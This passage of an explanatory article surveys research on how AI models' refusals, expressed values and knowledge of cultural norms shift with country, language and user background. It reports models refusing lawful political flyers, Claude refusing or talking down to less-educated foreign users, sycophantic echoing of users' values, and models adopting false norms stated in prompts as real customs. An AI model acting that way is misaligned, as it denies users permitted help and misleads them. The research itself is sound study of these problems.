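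*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) separated criticism from mobilisation, meaning help with organising other people. Anti-government content raised the refusal rate by 15.0 percentage points, and a request for help with collective action raised it by 27.1. The second effect was large even when the activity was lawful, peaceful and pro-government, which fits research on censors who worry more about collective action than about criticism. But Chinese-developed models also refused 42% of the anti-government requests that involved no organising. They probably didn't refuse because they misread these requests, since three models correctly classified 95.2% of them as non-mobilising when the researchers asked.

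### A test that could separate the causes

The Oversight Board acknowledges that it can't tell what causes the gap between restrictive and permissive countries. Among its ten jurisdictions, those with strict laws are also dangerous for protesters, have censored media and are mostly in Asia. An experiment could separate these factors by changing where the protest takes place and by using invented countries that no training text describes. The table shows whether each explanation predicts that the gap would remain.

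| Test | Silence in training text | Legal caution | Deliberate policy | Concern for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real countries, but the user and the protest are in Brisbane | Yes | Only if the model applies the wrong country's law | Yes | Mostly no |
| Invented countries, one of which punishes criticism | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Invented countries where criticism is legal, but police in one attack protesters | No | No | No | Yes |
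| Real countries, model before tuning | Yes | No | No | No |

The policy column is based on a rule about particular countries or leaders. An untuned model rarely refuses anything, so for the last test researchers would measure how readily it continues a half-written flyer. They could do this with any open model whose developer has also released the untuned version. Several causes may operate at once, and then each change would remove only part of the gap.

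### Which law should apply?

The Oversight Board judges the refusals by international human rights law. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information. The UN committee that interprets the covenant considers it incompatible with laws that punish criticism of the government. The covenant binds states, but under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should also respect human rights and look for ways to honour them when a government demands otherwise.

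There is also a case for respecting local law. A company that defies it may put its staff at risk, and a user in Bangkok who follows a chatbot's advice may go to prison. Countries set different limits on speech, for reasons that a foreign company has no obvious right to overrule. Germany, for example, bans Holocaust denial, which American law permits. Not every government has accepted the Board's standard. Saudi Arabia never joined the covenant, and China signed but has not ratified it.

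These arguments support applying Thai law in Thailand, but not to someone in Australia, where a flyer against the Thai king is legal. If a chatbot is meant to help with lawful political speech, the king's name is often a bad proxy for whether the user can legally make the flyer. Social media companies already have a narrower method, blocking a post only in the country where it is illegal. A chatbot could also warn a user in Thailand about the law, which would protect them better than a refusal that cites a nonexistent rule about world leaders.

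Following every law on the books would restrict far more than criticism of kings. UNESCO counts 160 countries where defamation is still a crime.

The Oversight Board wants companies to publish the demands governments make of them and to tell users which country's restriction affected an answer. It has no formal power over AI companies, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. Meta declined to comment on the findings, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond, Mia Osmonbekov reported in *Fortune* (2026).

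### Where the request comes from

The Board sent all its prompts from one country. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues varied both the location and the language in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They wrote 1,118 provocative statements and questions about politics, religion, sexuality, hate and other unsafe subjects, and translated them into 13 languages. They put a selection to 15 models, using private networks to reach the online ones from 12 countries, and collected over 700,000 replies.

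The study distinguishes hard moderation, a complete refusal, from soft moderation, which includes evasion, heavy disclaimers and false information. The abstract illustrates "geographic variation" with soft moderation rates of 14.3% in German contexts and 24.9% in Zulu contexts. But these figures are for prompts written in German and Zulu, averaged over all locations, so they don't show that people in Germany get franker answers than people in South Africa.

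They also leave out refusals, which were more common in German than in any other language (13.3%). With both kinds included, the totals were 27.6% for German and 33.8% for Zulu, which narrowed the gap from 10.6 percentage points to 6.2.

Even the smaller gap may not reflect caution. Soft moderation includes irrelevant replies and requests for clarification, which a model with weak Zulu would produce even when it isn't avoiding the topic. The study also counted it as soft moderation when a user called gay people a burden on society and the model replied that it strongly disagreed, although the model had withheld no information.

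The effect of a user's location is harder to assess, because companies don't offer the same models everywhere. Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%, but only three of the eight online models were available there. These included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest overall moderation rate of any model in the study (38.4%), but not GPT-4.1, which had the lowest (20.6%). Russia could therefore have the highest rate even if no model treated users there differently.

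Comparing one model across locations avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics over 50% of the time when queried from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. This is better evidence of a location effect, but Lipphardt and colleagues selected it as one of the largest differences among many combinations. They also asked each question only once per location and drew half of each question set at random, so the questions may have differed between the three countries.

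A model doesn't normally see a user's internet address, so if refusals do vary with where a request comes from, the cause is probably the company's software. Stating the user's location in the prompt made no significant difference to Qwen 2.5's refusals.

DeepSeek offers a clearer example of what such software might do. On statements about religion in China, the company's online service moderated 41.4% of replies, while the same model running on the researchers' own servers moderated about 24%. GPT-4o-mini moderated 1.7%. Over all subjects the two versions of DeepSeek were closer, with soft moderation at 26.8% online and 23.2% offline. (The abstract has this difference the wrong way round.)

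### Politicians at home and abroad

If deliberate rules cause refusals, those refusals should concern the subjects that matter most to the developer's government. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They asked 14 models to "tell me about" 2,371 political figures in each official UN language the model supported (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian or Spanish). Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals.

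The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, most often refused questions about people born in Russia, and had very high refusal rates in Russian. The Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, refused questions about people born in China more often than questions about others, but their highest refusal rates by language were in Arabic. Claude and GPT-4o refused most often in Chinese. The study used the same people in every language, so it can separate the effect of a question's subject from the effect of its language. These effects clearly differ for the Chinese models.

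Identical wording in refusals of many different questions suggests that a filter replaced the model's answers with a prepared message. GigaChat and YandexGPT often replied this way. Gemini returned errors instead, mostly when its default safety filters were on. With those filters on, it most often refused questions about people from the United States and other rich countries. Other refusals came from the models themselves, and some were harmless admissions that the model didn't know the person.

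A model that rarely refuses can still give incomplete answers. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out accusations or praise that at least 80% of the models included. Its answers were shorter than average, which may explain some of the omissions.

The Board found almost the reverse of this home-country pattern in several American models, which wrote flyers against Trump but refused to write them against foreign rulers. Rules made to satisfy a company's own government are therefore a poor explanation for the Board's findings, except perhaps for DeepSeek's results on China.

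### Where users say they come from

Users may also mention their own origins. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country. Claude 3 Opus declined to answer almost 11% of the time for less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.61% without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such increase.

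In some refusals, Claude told users that a question was beyond their experience, although it answered the same question correctly for others. It also avoided certain topics, including nuclear power, anatomy and the September 11 attacks, with less educated users from Iran or Russia.

A user's country mattered less on its own than in combination with education. Among highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were about equally accurate, while Claude was less accurate for the Iranians. A model may have treated foreign origin partly as a sign of how much the user could understand. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect.

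No one seems to have published a direct retest on newer models. The closest later evidence is Pourdavood's study of Claude Sonnet 4, in which naming the user's country hardly changed the values in the model's advice. That study didn't vary the user's education or English proficiency, the traits that made the most difference in 2024.

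## How the values a model expresses shift with language

Language can also change an answer without causing a refusal. Someone who asks in one language whether to quit a job may get encouragement, while someone who asks in another gets a list of risks, and neither would know that the answers differed. In July 2026 Anthropic published a study of such differences in 309,815 anonymized conversations with its Claude models. The study defines a value as a pattern in Claude's replies, such as encouragement or accuracy. As The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out, the study doesn't attribute values to Claude as an agent.

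### From 3,307 values to four axes

*Values in the Wild* (2025) had found 3,307 values in an earlier set of conversations, and Anthropic's researchers grouped these by hand into 339. They took conversations from two weeks in May 2026 in which the user had given Claude a subjective task. The sample drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and on the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. Sonnet 4.6 read every conversation and marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's replies. Claude also recorded the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed.

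Nobody can usefully compare 339 values across 20 languages one at a time. The researchers therefore looked for values that tend to occur together, and compressed the labels into a few axes. The position of conversation $i$ on an axis is roughly

$$a_i=\sum_{v=1}^{339} w_v\,(x_{iv}-\hat x_{iv}),$$

where $x_{iv}$ is 1 if value $v$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $\hat x_{iv}$ is how often that value would be expected given the task, the topic and the user's own values, and $w_v$ is the value's weight. Weights are positive for values at one end of the axis and negative for those at the other. A warm reply to someone in mourning, where warmth is normal, moves the position less than an equally warm reply about a spreadsheet.

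This analysis produced four axes. The first runs from deference (accommodating what the user wants) to caution about possible harm. The second runs from warmth to rigour, and the third from explaining in depth to doing only what the user asked. The fourth runs from candour, where Claude emphasizes its own uncertainty, to execution, where it delivers a polished, confident result. The table shows the languages that Anthropic places at the ends of the axes.

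| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

The languages differed most on warmth versus rigour, followed by candour versus execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude more often used polite language and humour and praised the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence.

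The four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the controls. Most of the movement along each axis happens between conversations in the same language, so the 15% is not the share of Claude's values that language explains. Languages may also differ in ways that none of the four axes measures, so the figure doesn't limit how much they differ.

A ranking of languages also shows little about how far apart they are. The differences between models give some sense of scale. The largest was on deference or caution, where Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution. If positions follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. Users seem to notice a shift of that size, since some have remarked that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other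 models. But with about 15,000 conversations per language, a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations between two languages would stand out from chance, so a language could rank first on an axis by a margin too small for its speakers to notice.

### What the controls leave in

The controls are there because people use Claude for different things in different languages. Suppose Claude is warm in 60% of conversations about relationships and 20% of those about business, whatever the language. If relationships make up 70% of conversations in one language and 30% in another, and the rest are about business, Claude will be warm in 48% of conversations in the first language and 32% in the second. Comparing conversations on the same topic removes this 16-point gap, which comes entirely from the mix of topics.

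The control for users' values accounts for Claude's imitation of users. In earlier research, Anthropic found that Claude tends to repeat the values users bring up, and that it strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of conversations. If people who write in Hindi are warmer towards Claude, Claude will be warmer in return, even if it would respond just as warmly to an equally warm Russian speaker.

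This control may remove too much. Some languages require polite forms that others lack, so part of what the study records as a user's politeness may come from the language. A user's tone late in a conversation may also be a response to Claude's earlier tone. In both cases, the adjusted figures would understate how differently Claude responds to users in different languages.

These results could also overstate the effect of language, because nobody assigned users to languages at random. Claude's Russian-speaking users might include more engineers who ask for feedback in a way that invites criticism but don't state any value that a label would capture. Age, profession and country all vary with language, and Anthropic lists them among the factors it has yet to study.

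The labelling could also bias the results. Sonnet 4.6, which did the labelling, belongs to the family of models under study and wrote a third of the conversations. If it reads ordinary Hindi courtesy as warmth, the models will seem warmer in Hindi than they are. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but it doesn't rule out some remaining bias between languages. Anthropic is also reassured that the three models' profiles match what its staff and users already thought of them. This only weakly supports the language results, because there were no earlier impressions to compare them with.

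More warmth tended to come with less rigour, but candour and execution, the two ends of the fourth axis, often appeared in the same conversation. Indonesian replies could therefore lie towards execution because they focus more on results, without being any less frank about what Claude doesn't know.

Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with plenty of data, and that some languages may be overrepresented in certain kinds of text, such as professional writing. The first suggestion fits the finding that Claude is most cautious in English, since caution learned from English safety examples also had its strongest effect in English in the Qwen3 experiment. It fits Claude's rigour in Russian less well, unless Claude was trained on a lot of Russian, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic could learn more by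 comparing the data it already has on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which had different character training. If both models are warmer in the same languages, the cause is less likely to be something that changed between them.

### The same question in several languages

Researchers can avoid the problem of different users by translating the same question into every language. For a magazine article, *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, Kelsey Piper (2025) wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, some phrased as requests for advice, and paid people to translate them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. She asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each question three times in each language.

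Most answers hardly changed from one language to another. When a parent who disapproved of homosexuality asked what to say to a gay son, ChatGPT recommended acceptance in every language. All the models told a woman whose husband had hit her that she was not to blame. In every language, they strongly rejected the claim that a son's education matters more than a daughter's, though many people in the countries concerned would agree with it.

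There were exceptions. When a user wanted to attend a protest that a sister thought dangerous, DeepSeek helped with the conversation in English, but in Chinese it also tried to talk the user out of going. ChatGPT did not do this, so the cause is probably DeepSeek's training rather than Chinese text in general. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT included good manners and hard work among its choices in Chinese, and put tolerance first in English. DeepSeek consistently put tolerance first in Chinese, so Chinese culture may not explain the difference in ChatGPT's answers.

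Piper's test used only three attempts per question, so it could easily miss moderate shifts. An answer that a model gives 20% of the time will not appear in three attempts about half the time. The test would have detected a wholly different outlook in Arabic, but it did not find one.

Numerical ratings can pick up smaller shifts. In 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive each is for society. They generally rated homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion lower in Arabic than in other languages, and they rated religion higher. Their ratings of democracy, free speech and gender equality changed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated nearly everything between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused to give any ratings in all 20 attempts. These results don't necessarily conflict with Piper's. A model that rates homosexuality 15 points lower in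 Arabic may still give the same advice to the father of a gay son if the shift is too small to change it.

In the chat window, Piper saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason about her questions in English and then answer in the user's language, which could also explain the uniform advice. Such a model would reach much the same conclusion in any language, though its wording could still pick up the habits of the language it writes in. This would account for both her results and Anthropic's, where the differences are largely in manner. The explanation remains a guess because she ran most of her questions through a programming interface, where she couldn't see the reasoning. Running the same prompts with reasoning switched off would test it.

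### Variation that doesn't follow populations

If a model's values change with language because it has absorbed the views of each language's speakers, its answers should differ where those speakers' views differ. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested this in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, using 13 questions from both the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Respondents rate how justifiable something is from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o-mini answered each question ten times in every language used in the surveys.

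Its answers did vary with language, but the languages that gave similar answers were often unrelated. They matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The comparison with real opinion went differently for each kind of question:

- On tax cheating, bribery, fare dodging and false benefit claims, the model condemned the act almost completely in every language, more strictly than people do.
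- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, populations differ widely. The model's answers differed much less, and stayed close to the views of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries.
- On the death penalty, suicide and prostitution, the model was more accepting than people outside those countries.
- On political violence, people nearly everywhere say that it is hard to justify. The model was more permissive and varied a great deal between languages.

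The second and fourth results are the most informative because copying public opinion would not produce them. The model was fairly uniform across languages where populations disagree, and it varied where they agree. For political violence, Vicario and colleagues suggest that the model may associate the phrase with different acts in different languages, some milder than others. If so, part of the variation comes from the meaning of the phrase rather than from moral judgment.

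The paper contradicts itself about the second group of questions. It says that the model was more restrictive than people outside the rich Western countries, but also that its answers clustered around the views of those Western countries, which are more accepting. If its answers did cluster there, the model must generally have been more permissive.

The method also produces some of the convergence between countries. Vicario and colleagues calculated each country's answer by averaging the model's answers in that country's survey languages, weighted by how many respondents used each. About 86% of Kenyan respondents used English and 14% used Swahili, so the model's answers for Kenya and Britain differ by only 14% of the difference between its Swahili and English answers, regardless of what Kenyans and Britons believe. Argentina and Mexico both used only Spanish, so the method gave them identical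 answers. The averaging can't explain why answers about abortion or divorce were so similar in languages that only one country uses.

Models more capable than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, may not fit each population's values more closely. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) followed families of models as they improved, through greater size or better training, and compared their answers in several languages with the World Values Survey. It found no consistent link between a model's ability in a language and its fit with the values of that language's speakers.

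A model needs a lot of Danish text to learn to write Danish well, but that skill doesn't determine which opinions it expresses when asked for its own in Danish. Later training may push every language towards the same answers. Improvement can even widen a gap, as it did for questions about China. In the ratings from 0 to 100, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 also varied more between languages than the smaller models in their families, though with so few models this could be chance.

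### Which shifts are errors?

A cue gap is an error only if the intended principle doesn't call for it, and there is often no such principle for tone. Anthropic asks for warmth, caution and honesty in *Claude's Constitution*, its final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, but doesn't specify how these should vary between languages. Anthropic says it doesn't yet know how much of the variation it found is desirable.

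It gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and who may come away with different impressions of how good the plan is. Nobody has reported testing this example, but it is useful for comparing the main views about what a model should do. Suppose the plan is promising, relies on a loan from relatives, and by its own figures runs out of money in the seventh month.

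### The same values with local manners

On one view, a model should apply the same values in every language and adapt only its manners. The Hindi reply could begin with the plan's strengths and criticize it gently, while the Russian one could open with the cash problem. Both readers should learn that the money runs out in month seven and that this is serious.

Piper defends the first half of this view. She thinks a model is simply right when it answers that a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son does, and she doesn't want companies to train a sexist model for people who would prefer one. She also likes the idea of people everywhere drawing on a shared picture of reality. She grants that her own society's perspective isn't neutral, but argues that no training could produce a model without a perspective.

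It is hard to decide which differences are only a matter of manners. Claude's warmth tended to come at the expense of rigour, so the shift in Hindi may affect the substance of its feedback as well as the politeness. If encouragement replaces the warning about cash, the reader loses information. Even if the warning is there, a reader may take "you might look again at the seventh month" as a minor suggestion. If Russian readers expect softer criticism than Claude gives them, they could make the opposite mistake and abandon a plan that only needed repair.

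*One Model, Many Personalities* (2026), a newsletter article by a product manager who builds multilingual software, argues that holding every language to the rigour of Claude's English would itself be a bias, and arguably a worse one. It also warns that text collected from the web doesn't always reflect how a language's speakers really behave, so some of Claude's warmth in Hindi may be an accident of the data. Both points seem right, so neither the English reply nor the present Hindi one can be treated as the correct answer without evidence from people who read Hindi.

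### Answers that follow a community's values

On a second view, often called steerable pluralism, a model should be able to adopt the values of a particular community when someone asks it to. This includes judgments about what is wise as well as manners. For example, whether it is wise to borrow from relatives depends partly on what one thinks families owe each other, so two communities could reasonably judge the same loan differently. A steerable model would judge it by the standards of the community the user chose.

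If Claude inferred the community from the language instead of using the chosen one, a Hindi-speaking investor who wants blunt criticism would have to ask for it, while a Russian speaker would get it by default.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) describes the values of individuals instead of groups. It infers a short text about each person's values from their past ratings and uses it to predict further ratings. Combining the profiles of a group's members can still recover the group's spread of opinion. In the plan example, a profile might record that the user dislikes flattery and cares more about independence than growth. The model could then respond to those values in either language, and writing in Hindi would change only the language of the reply.

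However, steering to individuals makes flattery harder to avoid. If a user's profile lists encouragement as something they value, a model could satisfy it by leaving out the cash problem. Anthropic has already found it unclear when Claude's habit of repeating users' values is good conversation and when it is sycophancy. A developer would need to separate what users can steer, such as the weight given to family obligations, from what they can't, such as arithmetic. That line is clear enough for the loan, but people disagree about whether users should be able to steer the answer to questions such as whether a wife may refuse a move that her husband wants. International human rights law could settle some of these cases, but it doesn't cover how bluntly to review a business plan.

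### Answers spread as opinion is spread

According to a third view, distributional pluralism, if 60% of a population would say one thing and 40% another, a model asked the same question many times should answer in those proportions. This is a sensible goal for a model that stands in for survey respondents, since always giving the majority's answer would make a divided country look unanimous. Reinforcement learning makes this goal hard to achieve because it turns modest majorities into near-certain answers.

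It works badly for the business plan. Suppose 60% of experienced Hindi-speaking reviewers would tell the user to go ahead and 40% would advise against it. A model that matched them would give two users with identical plans opposite advice 48% of the time ($2\times0.6\times0.4$). Each user sees only one answer, so neither benefits from the variety in the population. They would learn more from a single reply explaining that reviewers are divided and why. That is closer to another goal, sometimes called Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers the range of reasonable views. Piper wants something similar, a model that helps make the strongest case both for and against a user's position.

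Distributional matching can also reproduce views that count as errors under the first position. If a fifth of a population thinks a son should go to university before his sister does, a model matched to that population would give that advice to a fifth of the families who ask. This would be accurate in a survey simulation, but a chatbot would be giving some parents sexist advice at random.

These views disagree about tone, the loan and the daughter's education. All but the distributional view require the reply to mention the cash problem in both languages, and the distributional view would too if competent reviewers all noticed it. So testing should start with facts. Researchers could plant a dozen flaws in a business plan, have people translate it into Hindi and Russian, and ask for feedback many times in each language. Counting the flaws each reply mentions would show whether warmer replies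 leave out more of them. Researchers could then have Hindi and Russian readers read a reply in their own language and ask them how likely the plan is to succeed and what they would change first. If the replies mention the same flaws and the readers reach similar conclusions, the difference in warmth is probably a matter of manners. If Hindi readers miss the problem in the seventh month even though the reply mentions it, the wording is at fault, and those readers are best placed to decide how to fix it.

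## Whether a model knows a culture's norms or follows the country's name

A model can express approval of divorce and still know that most people in some country don't approve of it. The shifts in expressed values between Hindi and Russian concerned a model's own default answers, not its knowledge of what other people accept. That knowledge is hard to test because a prompt that names a country can produce a suitable answer in two ways. The model may know the country's norms, or the name may lead it to accept whatever else the prompt claims about them.

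### Turning a value survey into a test

Researchers can measure a model's default values by asking it a World Values Survey question unchanged, such as how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10. To measure its knowledge of a country's norms, they name the country, ask how people there would answer, and compare the prediction with the survey results.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, did this with ten survey questions, 40 countries and four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They asked each model what share $p_k$ of the population would choose each answer $k$, which gives a predicted average of

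$$\hat m=\sum_k k\,p_k .$$

If a model predicts that 30% of people will answer 1, 50% will answer 5 and 20% will answer 10, its predicted average is 4.8. Asking for these percentages works better than asking the same question a hundred times, because the variation between a model's answers may not match the disagreement between people. One version of the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", without naming a country, which shows whose answers the model predicts by default.

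When a country was named, the models generally placed it close to its latest surveyed position on the two value dimensions described earlier, but they lagged several years behind and rarely reproduced cases where a country's values had changed direction. Country names therefore bring out some knowledge of broad values. However, a model can come close to a country's position without telling countries apart. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models put every country near the middle of almost every scale, which would be a fairly small error for any country that really is near the middle.

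### Everyday norms in 90 societies

People write less about everyday norms, such as whether it is acceptable to sing on a bus, than about religion and divorce. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested four models on such norms. They used the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in each of ten situations) from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The models estimated the average rating for each scenario in each society.

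The study measured the size of the differences between societies separately from their pattern. Suppose three societies rate kissing in a park at −1, 0 and +1. A model that estimates −0.4, 0 and +0.4 gets the pattern right but only 40% of the spread. A model that estimates +0.4, 0 and −0.4 has the same spread but reverses the pattern.

| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the real spread | Correlation with the real pattern |
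|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raises these figures only a little, to 47–54% and 0.26–0.40.

The weak correlation seems the more serious problem. If estimates correlate with the truth at $r$, their squared error is smallest when their spread is $r$ times the real one. GPT-5's correlation was 0.27, so its error would have been smallest with about 27% of the real spread. Its estimates had 49%. The comparison is rough because these figures are averages over many scenarios, but it suggests that GPT-5 separated societies more than the correlation justified. Widening its estimates to the full spread would make them less accurate.

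Within a single society, the models ranked the 150 scenarios well, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. That takes much less cultural knowledge, since arguing at a funeral is presumably unwelcome almost everywhere.

Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models did better on behaviours that survey participants often called vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest the reason is that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in such behaviour. This is plausible, but 15 behaviours are too few to settle it.

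Accuracy also varied between societies. After removing each model's general tendency to rate a society's scenarios too high or too low, GPT-5's average error ranged from 0.60 points in the best-predicted society to 1.34 in the worst. Errors were smaller in more developed societies (correlations between −0.52 and −0.77). Development is confounded with the ratings themselves, however, so these correlations are not good evidence that the larger errors come from a shortage of text from poorer countries. The norms of more developed societies tended to be closer to the international average, and their ratings differed more from one scenario to another, both of which make a society easier to predict. Once Eriksson and colleagues accounted for these two features, most of the link with development disappeared, and in some models all of it did.

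The participants were not representative of their countries, and about 70% were students. This probably doesn't explain the weak results, because when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its correlation with the students' ratings rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

### What the local language adds

For 16 societies and 30 of the scenarios, the researchers repeated the questions in the language of the local survey. The correlation with the real pattern rose by 0.04 to 0.12, depending on the model, and the answers regained 22% to 69% of the missing spread.

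More variation in a model's answers helps only if it separates the right societies. Eriksson and colleagues asked models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Using a country's own language instead of English brought the differences between countries closer to the survey in two of the four models, but none of the changes was clearly larger than chance. Algeria and Saudi Arabia offer a cleaner test, because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic, even though the prompts named the country.

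When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. The models' estimates for the United States were themselves inaccurate. Real Americans' ratings ranked only between 4th and 24th among the 90 societies in closeness to the ratings the models gave when no society was named.

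### True norms and false ones

A chatbot often receives claims about a culture from the user or a retrieved document. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models check such claims against what they learned in training. Its benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios about 75 countries, based on the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs. In one scenario, a guest hands the host a wrapped birthday present, and the model is asked what the host should do with it. The prompt can name the country, Indonesia. It can also include the true norm, that people don't open gifts immediately, or a contradictory one, that they do.

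The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. Two other language models judged whether the advice fitted the documented norm, and they agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time.

The three models gave fitting advice 93–96% of the time when the prompt included the country and the true norm. When the prompt included the country and the contradictory norm instead, Llama gave fitting advice 17.6% of the time, Gemma 16.2% and Qwen 42.9%, all lower than when the prompt contained no cultural information.

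The next table shows how often a model adopted the stated norm, counting only cases where the norm opposed the answer the model gave without it.

| Stated norm | Llama (%) | Gemma (%) | Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, no country | 62.0 | 65.4 | 67.0 |
| True, country named | 85.4 | 85.1 | 85.3 |
| Contradictory, no country | 52.1 | 55.5 | 33.5 |
| Contradictory, country named | 74.2 | 77.4 | 48.9 |

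Naming the country made Llama and Gemma about 20 points more likely to accept both true and contradictory norms. But the results with and without the name cover partly different scenarios, because the name also changes a model's initial answer. Across all scenarios, naming the country lowered the share of answers that withstood a contradictory norm by 10.6 points in Llama and 8.6 in Gemma, and barely changed it in Qwen.

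These results show why a model can score high just by deferring to the prompt. A model that knew nothing about Indonesia but did whatever the prompt said would get every true-norm question right. The gap between how often a model accepts true norms and how often it accepts contradictory ones is more informative. With the country named, the gap was 11 points in Llama, 8 in Gemma and 36 in Qwen.

A country's name is a reasonable cue for accepting an unfamiliar custom. Gemma labeled the claim that people point with their chins as false when no country was given, but accepted it when the scene was set in Samoa, where the custom is real. But the name should also prompt a model to check the claim, and Llama and Gemma seldom seem to do so. They treat the name as a proxy for the claim's truth. Similarly, *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* found that most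 of the reward models it tested reacted more to labels and wording than to cultural content.

Going along with a false norm isn't always a mistake, since a user may be describing an imaginary case or their own family's habits. The model's claims about the country matter more. In a small sample of answers that followed a contradictory norm, Qwen attributed the norm to the prompt in 12 of 15 cases, while Llama presented it as the country's real custom in 12 of 15. For example, Llama normally answers that declining a second helping is polite in Sweden, but when the prompt stated the opposite, it answered that declining is impolite there.

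How often the models kept their answers depended heavily on the source of the contradictory norm. When the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, each model kept only 5–8% of its answers. When the user expressed doubt about the norm, Llama kept 43%, Gemma 60% and Qwen 91%. Qwen is therefore better at rejecting claims without a source, but most claims that a chatbot looks up will have one.

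### What happens inside the models

When a prompt includes a false norm, a wrong answer could mean that the model lacked the knowledge or that the prompt overrode it. To find out which, Arif and colleagues blocked Llama and Gemma from using the words of the false norm while generating an answer. They looked at scenarios that each model had answered correctly from the country's name alone. Without the block, Llama still answered correctly in 25.5% of these scenarios and Gemma in 17.6%. Blocking the norm in every layer raised these rates to 88.9% and 85.7%.

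Blocking the false norm in every layer gives only weak evidence that the models had the knowledge all along. It is nearly the same as never stating the norm, and the researchers had chosen scenarios that the models got right when no norm was stated. Blocking the norm in only a few layers gives more convincing evidence. Doing so in four of Llama's 32 layers raised the rate of right answers to 66.0%, and in six of Gemma's 48 to 73.2%, even though the other layers still had access to the false norm. True norms took effect at the same depth, so these models appear to process a stated norm in much the same way whether or not it is true.

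The internal measurements also support the finding about an American default. Naming the United States changed the models' internal state less than naming any of the other 74 countries. Country names that changed that state more also tended to improve the advice more.

Training can make models more resistant to contradictory norms, but teaching them more facts is not enough. When the researchers trained Llama on correct advice about named countries, its share of fitting advice rose from 58.6% to 70.4%, but its resistance to contradictory norms fell from 17.3% to 5.7%, apparently because it had learned to rely even more on the prompt. Adding examples that corrected a false norm raised resistance to 85.4%, and to 85.9% for eight countries left out of training. However, the share of fitting advice after a true norm fell from 93.3% to 86.9%.

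Llama did surprisingly well on the left-out countries, giving better advice after reading a false norm than after reading none. From the country's name alone, it gave fitting advice only 68.2% of the time. A false norm does at least show which behaviour the question is about. But one language model wrote all the true and false norms, so Llama may have learned to recognise how the false ones are phrased. Testing it on false norms written by people would show whether that happened.

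### Norms that people may decline to follow

Even a model that knows a norm has to decide how binding it is. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tests six models on scenarios in which a country's norm conflicts with someone's personal preference. At a family dinner in Ukraine, for example, a guest can finish the meal, as custom suggests, or leave some food to show that they are full. The models had to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

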